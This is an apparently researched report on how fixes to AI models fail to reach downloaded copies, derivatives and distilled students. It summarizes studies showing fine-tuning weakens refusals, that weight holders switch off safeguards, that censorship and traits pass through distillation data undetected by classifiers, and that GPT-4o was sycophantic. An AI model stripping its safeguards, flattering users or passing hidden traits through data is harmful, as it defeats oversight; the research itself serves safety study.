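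The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the shutdown, called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". The group, which describes itself as a global coalition of users and developers, accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last. It had a good case on the narrow question of notice, because two weeks is short for people who had been told to expect plenty of warning, even if OpenAI's written minimums apply to the API and not to ChatGPT.

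Developers had more practical complaints. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who built assistants with lasting personalities reported that the proposed replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary in creative tasks. The developer asked OpenAI to keep chatgpt-4o-latest available as an older option. Another participant called the post inaccurate. The thread doesn't establish who was right, but a developer who had built a character around one model's manner could reasonably find a more capable model worse.

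Some critics took the users' attachment as a reason to retire the model. One of them, Terre, argued that GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of how well it had learned to please people. He may be partly right, given what happened in April 2025. But his argument is hard to test, because any user's objection counts as evidence for it, and someone who used GPT-4o to draft short stories might miss it for ordinary reasons.

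Retiring a model takes it away from both the people it was harming and the people it was helping, and the provider alone decides when. Some users have looked for a way to keep access. One request on OpenAI's forum is for the company to publish the weights of Sora 2, its video model, before shutting it down. If OpenAI agreed, it could still stop hosting the model, but it could not switch off the copies people had downloaded.

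## Open weights: copies with no update channel

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from its users because it controlled which models its servers ran. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights the public can download and run, cannot withdraw copies that other people have made.

### How the copies spread

A developer usually releases an open-weight model by uploading its files to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. A small model doesn't take up much space. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* lists the files of a language model that Meta released in 2024. Four files, about 15 gigabytes in total, hold the weights. A few much smaller ones hold the settings, the licence and the vocabulary the model uses to split text into tokens.

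Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, and another organisation, Unsloth, shares its own copy. Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1* gives instructions for installing server software that stores the weights on the user's machine and answers requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. Neither the weights nor the requests pass through DeepSeek.

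One downloaded copy can serve many people. Unity's *DeepSeek* lists 16 models that a computing cluster for university researchers downloaded on 10 February 2025 and keeps in a shared folder. DeepSeek released an improved version of R1, called R1-0528, that May, but a researcher who loads R1 from the folder still gets the older weights.

People also upload the files again under their own names. For example, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* on NousResearch's Hugging Face page is a copy of Meta's model. Meta expected this, and the licence in its *Llama 3.1 8B* requires anyone who distributes copies to include a notice naming the licence.

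Companies can also run the weights as a paid service. The chip maker NVIDIA added R1-0528 to its service on 9 June 2025, 12 days after DeepSeek put the model on Hugging Face.

### What happens to each correction

Suppose a clinic uses a downloaded model to summarise patients' letters, and the model tends to leave out drug allergies. Before the developer can correct this, someone has to report it, because a model on the clinic's computer sends nothing back to the developer. OpenAI, by contrast, caught the GPT-4o problem in April 2025 partly by monitoring how people were using ChatGPT.

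Once the developer knows about a problem, it can edit the system prompt in its own chat application. A change there doesn't reach the clinic or the tenants' charity, because both write their own prompts.

A new classifier has the same limitation. The developer can run it on its own traffic, which doesn't include the clinic's requests, or release it for people to install beside the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off such external safeguards. The clinic would probably want the classifier, but someone using the model to write scam emails would not.

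The developer can also train a repaired checkpoint and upload it, but the clinic's software keeps loading the old files from its own disk. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint on the developer's servers or Hugging Face page doesn't fix the clinic's copy either, because it doesn't change files that someone has already saved.

Open weights have no equivalent of API retirement, because the clinic doesn't depend on a server that the developer could shut down. No failed requests would alert the clinic, and its summaries would keep omitting allergies.

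The developer can still publish a new version, warn people and take the old files off its page. How much a warning helps depends on what is in it. DeepSeek announced R1-0528 on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, as a "minor" upgrade, and according to Outlook Business' *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Releases Updated R1 Model on Hugging Face*, the model's page lacked a detailed description at first. The word "minor" alone was not enough for users to judge whether to switch, because the benchmark results that NVIDIA reproduces show large changes. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 8.5 to 17.7 per cent, while the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 30.1 to 27.8 per cent.

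Taking the files down makes a model harder to find, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research assessment that over 100 experts helped prepare, nevertheless concludes that there is no way to perform "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Motivated people can still use a copy that someone has stored or put on another site.

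The word "wholesale" matters, because a developer may still persuade some holders to replace their copies. The hosts of closed models can roll out fixes universally, as Bengio and colleagues write, but OpenAI and Anthropic promise to keep pinned snapshots unchanged, so in practice a fix to the weights often doesn't reach those either. Unlike the publisher of open weights, though, a provider can break its promise or retire the snapshot in an emergency.

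Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version after the sycophantic update, but its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, "was not reversible". When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Because the same company released both models, the comparison isolates the effect of publishing the weights fairly well. However, OpenAI never tried to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison is between an actual reversal and a hypothetical one. The GPT-4o rollback also only replaced one version with another, which makes it a weaker example of reversing a model's release altogether.

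### How this differs from patching software

Anyone can copy open-source software too, and its developers repair it all the time. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can Open Be Too Open?* whether the security benefits of open source carry over to language models. They find that the benefits mostly don't, even in the most favourable case, a fully transparent model whose developer publishes the training data and training code as well as the weights.

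When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source program, a programmer typically fixes it by changing a few lines of code. The project publishes the new version, and package managers and automatic updaters deliver it to users. If the project supports reproducible builds, anyone can verify the downloaded program by compiling the published code and checking that the result matches bit for bit.

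A language model has no lines of code that correspond to a particular behaviour, so developers cannot fix a flaw by editing its code. The cheaper repairs are fine-tuning and unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from the model. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which these methods were unreliable and sometimes taught the model to hide the flaw better. They conclude that only retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove a flaw, which is too expensive to do every time someone reports a problem.

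Developers have no established way to push a patch to copies of an open-weight model that are already running, and people who run a copy offline may never hear about the patch. Some users will have fine-tuned their copy, so the patch may not work on it or may break what they have built.

Users also can't verify a model by retraining it. Training is not deterministic, so the same code and data almost never produce exactly the same weights twice, and few organisations could afford to retrain a model. Most open-weight developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, don't publish their training data, which retraining would require. A user can test whether a repaired checkpoint behaves better but can't confirm that the developer trained it as described.

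Zingg and colleagues' most important point is that the people harmed by an unpatched model may not be the people running it. A security hole in a program usually harms whoever runs it, so they have a reason to update, and each update leaves attackers with one fewer target. But if a model will explain how to make a biological weapon in response to a cleverly worded request, the person asking doesn't want the fix, and the potential victims may never use the model. Thousands of honest users could install the new version without making anyone safer.

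That argument is convincing for misuse, but it doesn't cover every fault. The clinic with the unreliable summaries is in much the same position as a company running insecure software. The fault harms the clinic or its patients, and the clinic would install a better version if it knew of one. For such faults, the missing update channel matters more than the missing incentive.

Most corrections are also useful without certainty that the fault is gone. OpenAI made GPT-4o less sycophantic without retraining it from scratch, and Zingg and colleagues themselves accept that even retraining may not produce a model that gives only safe answers. If further training made the clinic's model omit allergies a tenth as often, it would be well worth doing, even though nobody could prove the fault was gone. Certainty matters much more when a single failure could be catastrophic or when a hostile user will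 search for remaining faults.

Holders of open weights can alter the model themselves, which gives them one advantage over API customers. Zingg and colleagues mention knowledge-editing methods that let anyone add corrected facts to a model within minutes, and users can add their own guardrails. The clinic could fine-tune its copy on letters that mention allergies without waiting for the developer, but it would need the skill to do so and would have to notice the problem first.

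The software comparison also slightly overstates how reliably software gets updated, because many projects put off updating the libraries they depend on for fear that a new version will break something. Models do have a rough version of an update channel. Hugging Face keeps each model in a versioned store, and a program can request either an exact revision or just the model by name. If it gives only the name, it gets whatever files are there the next time it downloads them.

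*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found only 12 per cent of projects specified a revision. In principle, a model's developer could therefore update many of the rest by replacing the files under the existing name. DeepSeek instead released R1-0528 on a separate page and left the original R1 in place, so programs that named R1 continued to receive the old model. That protected users from an unannounced change, as a pinned API snapshot does, but they also missed the improvement.

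### Hosted copies and private copies

Some copies outside the developer's control can still be corrected if the developer persuades the company hosting them. When a company such as NVIDIA serves an open-weight model, it can add a classifier, switch to a newer checkpoint or stop offering the model, and the change affects everyone who uses the model through that company.

A host may refuse or delay. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and they expect the competition to lower prices. Competition also means that if one host adds a filter its customers dislike, they can move to another that runs the same weights without it.

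To get private copies corrected, the developer has to persuade each holder separately, and it may not know who they are. A copy can be private wherever the computer is. A business that rents a cloud server and installs the weights itself controls that copy much as it would on its own premises, although the cloud company could close its account.

The reach of a correction depends heavily on how much of a model's use goes through hosts. If ten companies handled nine-tenths of the requests to a model, its developer could correct most of its use by contacting those ten. Casper and colleagues warn that the use of open-weight models is often hard to track because it is dispersed. Download figures don't show the share that goes through hosts either, since a host might download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while someone else might download it and never run it.

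A model's size gives a rough clue to how much of its use happens on private copies. R1 has about 685 billion weights, which take up about 685 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most individuals who use the full model probably do so through a company or institution that runs it. Meta's 15-gigabyte model can run on a good home computer, so private copies may account for much more of its use than they do for the full R1. That makes small models harder to correct, though they are also generally less capable.

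### Whether people move to newer versions

A published repair helps only if people switch to it. The best evidence on this comes from Banyongrakkul and colleagues, who studied how open-source programs change the models they rely on. They searched GitHub for Python projects that load models from Hugging Face and kept 323 with a regular history of releases. They extracted the model names from each release's code and compared them with those in the previous release. As a baseline, they tracked changes to ordinary software libraries in the same projects over the same period.

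Projects changed which models they used in 14.4 per cent of the 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, and which libraries in 38.1 per cent. They mostly added new models and kept the old ones. Of 1,426 model changes, 88.6 per cent added a model, 8.3 per cent removed one, and only 3.1 per cent were migrations from one model to another. By contrast, 38.9 per cent of library changes were updates to a newer version.

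The researchers also found developers' explanations for 328 of the changes. The most common reasons were to add a feature or to test the program. Developers made four changes because a model's output was poor or inconsistent, and 11 after an update to a model or to the software around it. None of the 20 categories of explanation concerns a safety fix.

The study shows that replacing a model is rare in these projects, which are better maintained than most, but it doesn't prove that developers ignore corrections. The method can barely detect a move to a newer version of the same model, because only 86 of the 539 model names in the sample indicated a version. It also misses model names that a program reads from a settings file. Many of the models are small components for tasks such as labelling text, which may have no newer version and no fault worth correcting. Most developers who used retired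 API models moved late even though a shutdown forced them to, and nothing comparable forces the owner of a downloaded model to move.

Download counts are a second, cruder kind of evidence. DeepSeek's Hugging Face pages show monthly downloads for old and new models side by side. The copies of those pages date from about late 2025 and from May 2026.

| When | Older model | Monthly downloads | Newer model | Monthly downloads |
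|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | R1 | 1.21 million | R1-0528 | 476,000 |
| May 2026 | V3.2-Exp | 204,000 | V3.2 | 4.09 million |
| May 2026 | V3.2 | 4.09 million | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | 2.59 million and 1.53 million |

R1 offers the cleanest comparison because its successor, R1-0528, is the same size and should run on the same hardware. Months after R1-0528 appeared, people were still downloading the original two and a half times as often. But downloaders do sometimes abandon an old version, as V3.2 drew 20 times as many downloads as the earlier, experimental V3.2-Exp. The V4 figures are harder to interpret. V4-Pro is larger than V3.2 and V4-Flash is much smaller, so neither is a straightforward replacement, and both were too recent to have had time to catch up.

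Old models can stay popular for years. *Models*, a list compiled by the Hugging Face user MD-J1, showed R1 at 777,000 monthly downloads in mid-2026, over a year after R1-0528 came out. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 14.8 million. Many of those downloads are probably automatic, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers often add small models just to test their software. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, both released in 2024.

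People can have good reasons for choosing an older model. A scientist repeating an experiment needs the original weights, and a company that has tested R1 thoroughly may not want to start again with another model. Download counts don't show whether anyone is using a model, and they miss use that involves no new download. The researchers who share Unity's folder could run R1 every day without adding to DeepSeek's download figures.

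## Fine-tuned, merged and compressed derivatives

Many people who download an open-weight model change its weights, and some share the result. The changed model is called a derivative, and the model it was made from is its parent. Some derivatives keep the parent's faults, and some have new ones.

### Four kinds of derivative

To fine-tune a model, someone copies all of its weights and trains the copy on further examples, such as a law firm's past letters, which shifts the weights slightly. The result is a complete model that runs without the original's files, so later changes to the original do not affect it.

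An adapter stores changes to the parent model in a small separate file and leaves the parent's weights unchanged. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that the maker wants to adjust, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that the short side of each thin matrix is 16 numbers long, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. The adapter file contains none of the parent's weights, so anyone who uses it also needs the parent. If someone adds BA to W and saves the sum, the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model that works without the parent.

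Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging the corresponding numbers. The models must have the same layout and often descend from a common ancestor. The merged model runs without the originals.

Quantization reduces a model's memory use by storing each weight at lower precision. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A four-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values available to its small group of weights, which would shrink Meta's 15-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes. No training takes place, so the quantized model normally behaves much like its parent. Once converted, it no longer depends on the parent.

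A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and need not copy any of its weights.

### When the parent changes after its children

Suppose that other people build on the clinic's model, the one that leaves out drug allergies, before its developer repairs it.

| Date | Event | What the maker must redo to get the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer releases the model | |
| 9 March | A hobbyist quantizes it to four bits | Convert the repaired weights |
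| 7 April | A software firm fine-tunes it on 5,000 medical letters | Repeat the training from the repaired weights and test the result |
| 20 April | A university trains an adapter that improves its Welsh | Test the adapter on the repaired weights, and perhaps train a new one |
| 18 May | A researcher merges the firm's model with another derivative tuned for legal work | Wait for new versions of both models, then merge them |
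| 1 June | The developer publishes repaired weights on a new page | |

None of the four derivatives changes on 1 June. The hobbyist has the easiest job, and anyone else can convert the repaired weights if the hobbyist has lost interest. The firm needs its 5,000 letters, which it may have deleted to protect patients' privacy. The researcher who merged two models can't do anything until other people have redone theirs.

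Real families can be much larger. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the relationships between models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantized versions that anyone could easily redo. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models all descended from those two. If IBM repaired Granite and the makers of those two models did nothing, nearly nine-tenths of the family would have no repaired parent to rebuild from.

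### An adapter on an updated parent

The Welsh adapter is the hardest case because it still depends on the parent. If F is the change the developer made to repair a matrix W, loading the adapter onto the repaired model gives W + F + BA. This contains both the repair and the Welsh training, so the university might seem to have nothing to do.

However, the effects of separate changes to a neural network's weights don't simply add up. The university trained BA on top of W, and the developer chose F without BA present. Together they might work well, or the adapter might bring back some of the fault, or the repair might make the model's Welsh worse. The combination is probably safest if the repair is small and changes parts of the model that the adapter doesn't. The university can find out only by testing the model on both Welsh and allergies. If the developer had changed the size of the matrices,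 as often happens in a new generation of models, the adapter wouldn't load.

Whether anyone runs this combination depends on how their software finds the parent. An adapter usually comes with a settings file that names the parent. Because the developer put the repaired weights on a new page, as DeepSeek did with R1-0528, the software would keep loading the old parent and the fault would remain. If the developer had instead replaced the files under the old name, new downloads would pair the adapter with weights that nobody had tested it on. The adapter is thus the only one of the four derivatives that the developer could improve or worsen without its maker doing anything.

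Han and Takahashi's *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that an adapter can work on a model other than the one it came from. They used a safety-trained parent model to calculate a small adapter that strengthens refusals, without further training, and loaded it onto eight related versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The average safety score rose by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points by which those models had trailed the parent. In a family of Alibaba's Qwen models, the safety gains came with larger losses in general ability and in willingness to answer harmless questions.

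The adapter is much simpler than one that teaches a language, and it wasn't tested on an updated parent, so the result is only weak evidence about the Welsh case. It does suggest an easier way to repair a family of models, in which the developer publishes one small patch for all the derivatives instead of waiting for each maker to start again. But everyone who runs a derivative would still have to find the patch and load it.

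### Flaws that derivatives inherit

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the firm in the example removed the parent's fault by training its model on medical letters. The paper tests whether a fine-tuned model's habits come mainly from its parent or from its fine-tuning data.

The researchers looked at 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. In one, a model prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate, though the two are equivalent. The researchers took two parent models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and a set of instruction examples associated with each. They fine-tuned both models on both sets, three times per combination with different random seeds, producing 12 models to compare.

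Models with the same parent had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the examples were not the main cause of the biases. On the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models fit their groups better, grouping by parent scored 0.104, grouping by examples 0.028, and random groups 0.014. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had already made.

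Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap considerably, and the main experiment had only two parents. The researchers also used general instruction data, not examples designed to remove a particular bias. A firm that included many letters mentioning allergies might well fix its own model. But fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can't be relied on to remove the parent's faults.

Testing the parent may not reveal such a fault either. The parent models T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean the opposite of the human bias. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning examples, most of the models kept the direction associated with their parent. Each parent apparently had a tendency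 that its score didn't show, so its developer could easily have found nothing to correct.

### Safety training that fine-tuning weakens

A derivative can also be less safe than its parent, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even if none of the new training examples is harmful. In 2023, Qi and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instruction data, and both then gave more harmful answers.

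Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how reliable the effect is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two common sets of harmless instructions, each with 14,624 examples. They trained for five passes through the data and repeated every run with five random seeds. After each pass, they saved a checkpoint and gave it 440 harmful requests. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case.

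After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the random seed. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same instructions. This version was much less harmful than the models trained on human-written answers, which suggests that most of the damage came from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

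The parent models may have had little safety training to lose. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but link to versions without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral use for such models. If those were base models, fine-tuning may only have made them better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

A later study involving three of the same researchers, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), removes this doubt and gives a milder result. The team took the instruction-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models with between one and eight billion weights, fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets, and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both eight-billion-weight models were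 about as safe as at the start, a four-billion-weight Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge classed many of these replies as unsafe, although answering "B" to a question about making a weapon is useless rather than dangerous. The choice of benchmark and judge could also change whether fine-tuning appeared to have made a model less safe.

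Published derivatives vary just as much. Han and Takahashi scored eight relatives of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and found that they were on average 4.9 points less safe and 4.8 points more willing to help with cyberattacks. But one of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, so it had no such training to lose. Without it, the averages fall to about 3.1 and 0.6 points. The remaining seven range from 14 points less safe than the parent to six points safer. The fine-tuned Qwen models showed no average loss of safety.

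Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their parent models, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. Compression may also have some effect. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that models quantized to two bits are more vulnerable than those quantized to four or eight.

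A clinic can't assume that a derivative is either as safe as its parent or much less safe, so it has to test the particular model it plans to use.

### Who can repair a derivative

When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the parent's developer may have nothing to correct, because the parent still refuses. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fine-tuner is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. Its software library brings together four families of repair methods, which differ in what the fine-tuner must have to use them.

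The quickest way to restore a derivative's safety training is to patch its finished weights. The maker subtracts the original model's weights before safety training from its weights after it, which isolates the changes that safety training made. Adding some of those changes to the derivative takes seconds and requires no further training, but the maker needs both sets of weights, and not every developer publishes the model from before safety training. The maker can instead repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects the safety training. This takes hours and is possible only for someone who still has the original fine-tuning examples.

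Unlearning works only if the maker can list the material that the model should stop producing. Steering adjusts the model's internal calculations while it answers but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who copies the model without the steering gets the unrepaired version.

Seth and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether safety training can be separated cleanly from a model's other abilities. If it can't, a patch that restores refusals might also damage the skill that fine-tuning added.

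Patching with the old parent's safety training won't fix the allergy fault, because the parent had that fault too. In principle, the firm could add the developer's repair, F, to its own weights instead of retraining, but it would face the same uncertainty as the university, because the developer calculated F for a slightly different model.

The firm can often tell which problem it has by giving the parent the same prompts. If the parent makes the same mistake, the fine-tuned model probably inherited it, and the firm should look for a repaired version of the parent. If the parent answers well, fine-tuning has probably weakened something or, as with belief bias, brought out a hidden tendency. After retraining from a repaired parent, the firm should run the tests again, because fine-tuning might weaken the repair too.

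### Derivatives on a provider's platform

When a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer a new model name to call. OpenAI shuts down these fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, including any that customers have forgotten about.

OpenAI's timeline for its fine-tuning service says that customers can use fine-tuned models until OpenAI has "deprecated" the base model. "Deprecated" presumably refers to the base model's shutdown date, because otherwise the two rules would conflict.

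Retirement can remove a faulty derivative, but it doesn't give the customer a repaired one. OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service that customers would use to make a replacement, in stages ending in January 2027. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A customer who loses a fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14 January won't be able to repeat the training on a newer model through the self-service platform. Some will manage with a longer prompt, and others may fine-tune an open-weight model, which OpenAI could not retire.

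A derivative made from downloaded weights keeps working even if the developer takes down the parent model. A takedown affects an adapter more, because a new user also needs a copy of the parent, but anyone who kept one could supply it.

### Finding a model's relatives

A developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. Laufer and colleagues collected records for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and some of the families they reconstructed span nearly 40 generations. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 derivatives of four small models.

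Both counts rely on tags in which makers state what their model came from, so they exclude models that are untagged or were never uploaded. The true families are therefore larger than the recorded ones, perhaps much larger, since a company has little reason to publish a model it fine-tuned for its own use.

Other records also get thinner with each generation. Hugging Face lets makers describe a model in a document called a model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had none. Models with recorded relatives nearly always had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with wording that marked the text as automatically generated. Automatic text can help, though, because the software that writes the card can also fill in the parent's name.

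Licences could provide another clue, but across about 320,000 recorded links, the derivative had a different licence from its parent 15 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet Gemma derivatives with a different licence, for example, most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't require this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness might explain some of the changes just as well, if makers keep a template's default licence.

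When the records are missing, investigators can compare the weights. Models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights, but a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. A close match shows that two models are related but not which came first. Laufer and colleagues describe research that found that models with larger weights overall tend to be higher up the family tree, which gives a partial clue to the order. Merged models are harder to trace because each weight may be a blend of several parents' weights.

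Outsiders can't see the weights of a model offered only through an API, so they have to infer its parent from its behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that this is sometimes possible. When a standard algorithm sorted their models into two groups by detailed patterns of bias, the groups matched the parents with only two exceptions. But there were only two possible parents, and picking the right one from thousands would be much harder.

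In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider model identification useful for studying how models spread. Casper and colleagues list it among the areas where open-weight models need more technical research. They also note that these models are often modified many times in different countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. A developer who could trace every modification would at least know whom to contact.

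Some of those people would ignore the message. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the people who did this have no reason to want a safer parent model.

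## Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. Fine-tuning, merging or quantizing a model requires its weights, but distilling it requires only its answers, so people can distil a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers.

### How distillation works

In the simplest method, the student's developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them until it answers in much the same way. Researchers call this hard-label distillation because the training data contains only the token the teacher output at each position.

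Soft-label distillation uses the probabilities behind that choice. Suppose that after the words "allergic to", the teacher gives 70 per cent to "penicillin", 20 per cent to "latex" and 10 per cent to everything else. A soft label records all three figures, whereas a saved answer records only the chosen word. Training reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q. A common measure of this gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. A student that gives 40, 40 and 20 per cent has a divergence of about 0.18, and a perfect match has zero. API customers usually can't use this method in full, because they receive text and at most some of the probabilities.

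Neither method copies any weights. The student can be a different size from the teacher and start from another company's model. Its only connection to the teacher is that the teacher's answers shaped its training, so comparing the two models' weights wouldn't show that they are related.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

Developers often distil their own models to offer smaller, cheaper versions. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models that it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Their weights derive from Qwen or Llama, and they learned their way of reasoning from R1. Repairing R1 would not change any of the six.

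The students did well on maths and coding tests but picked up almost none of R1's political censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 had refused or had answered with stock text favourable to China. Only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of these prompts, depending on the student, produced a censored answer, most likely because DeepSeek's samples contained very few political questions.

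The researchers then trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, about 3 per cent of the data, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The censorship also spread to other political topics. The student's scores on maths and science tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. A small number of examples can pass a fault to a student, but a student whose training data does not contain the fault may well not acquire it.

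### Traits that the data never mentions

In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors reported an exception, which they named subliminal learning. They found that a student model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a test for subliminal learning. The experimenters give a teacher model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers without the owl prompt, and ask the student for its favourite animal. They also train a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no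 owl prompt.

In the original experiment with GPT-4.1, student models named owls over 60 per cent of the time, against a comparison figure of about 12 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and co-authors gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point helps a trait pass from teacher to student. In simplified form, suppose the student starts with weights W and the teacher has weights W + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and one small training step to reduce that difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of JᵀJd and d is the squared length of Jd,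 which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if all the prompts are about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning used in the original experiments. In their most striking result, a Qwen student whose teacher had a prompt about Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a Mistral model, and students chose a few animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that had been prompted to favour them. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the Qwen panda teacher's numbers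 from the control numbers, so a company screening such data would probably have found nothing wrong.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found that it depended on the adapter's rank and on the prompt, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. One student model named wolves 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt from its training and 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

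The claim about training all the weights doesn't hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights. They also tested whether teacher and student must share a base model. When the two shared one, 97 per cent of students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students beat every control, with a median increase of only 0.8 points.

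A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but transfer through saved numbers is much weaker without one. The shared base matters less when the student trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities. With these, Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can hold more information than lists of numbers.

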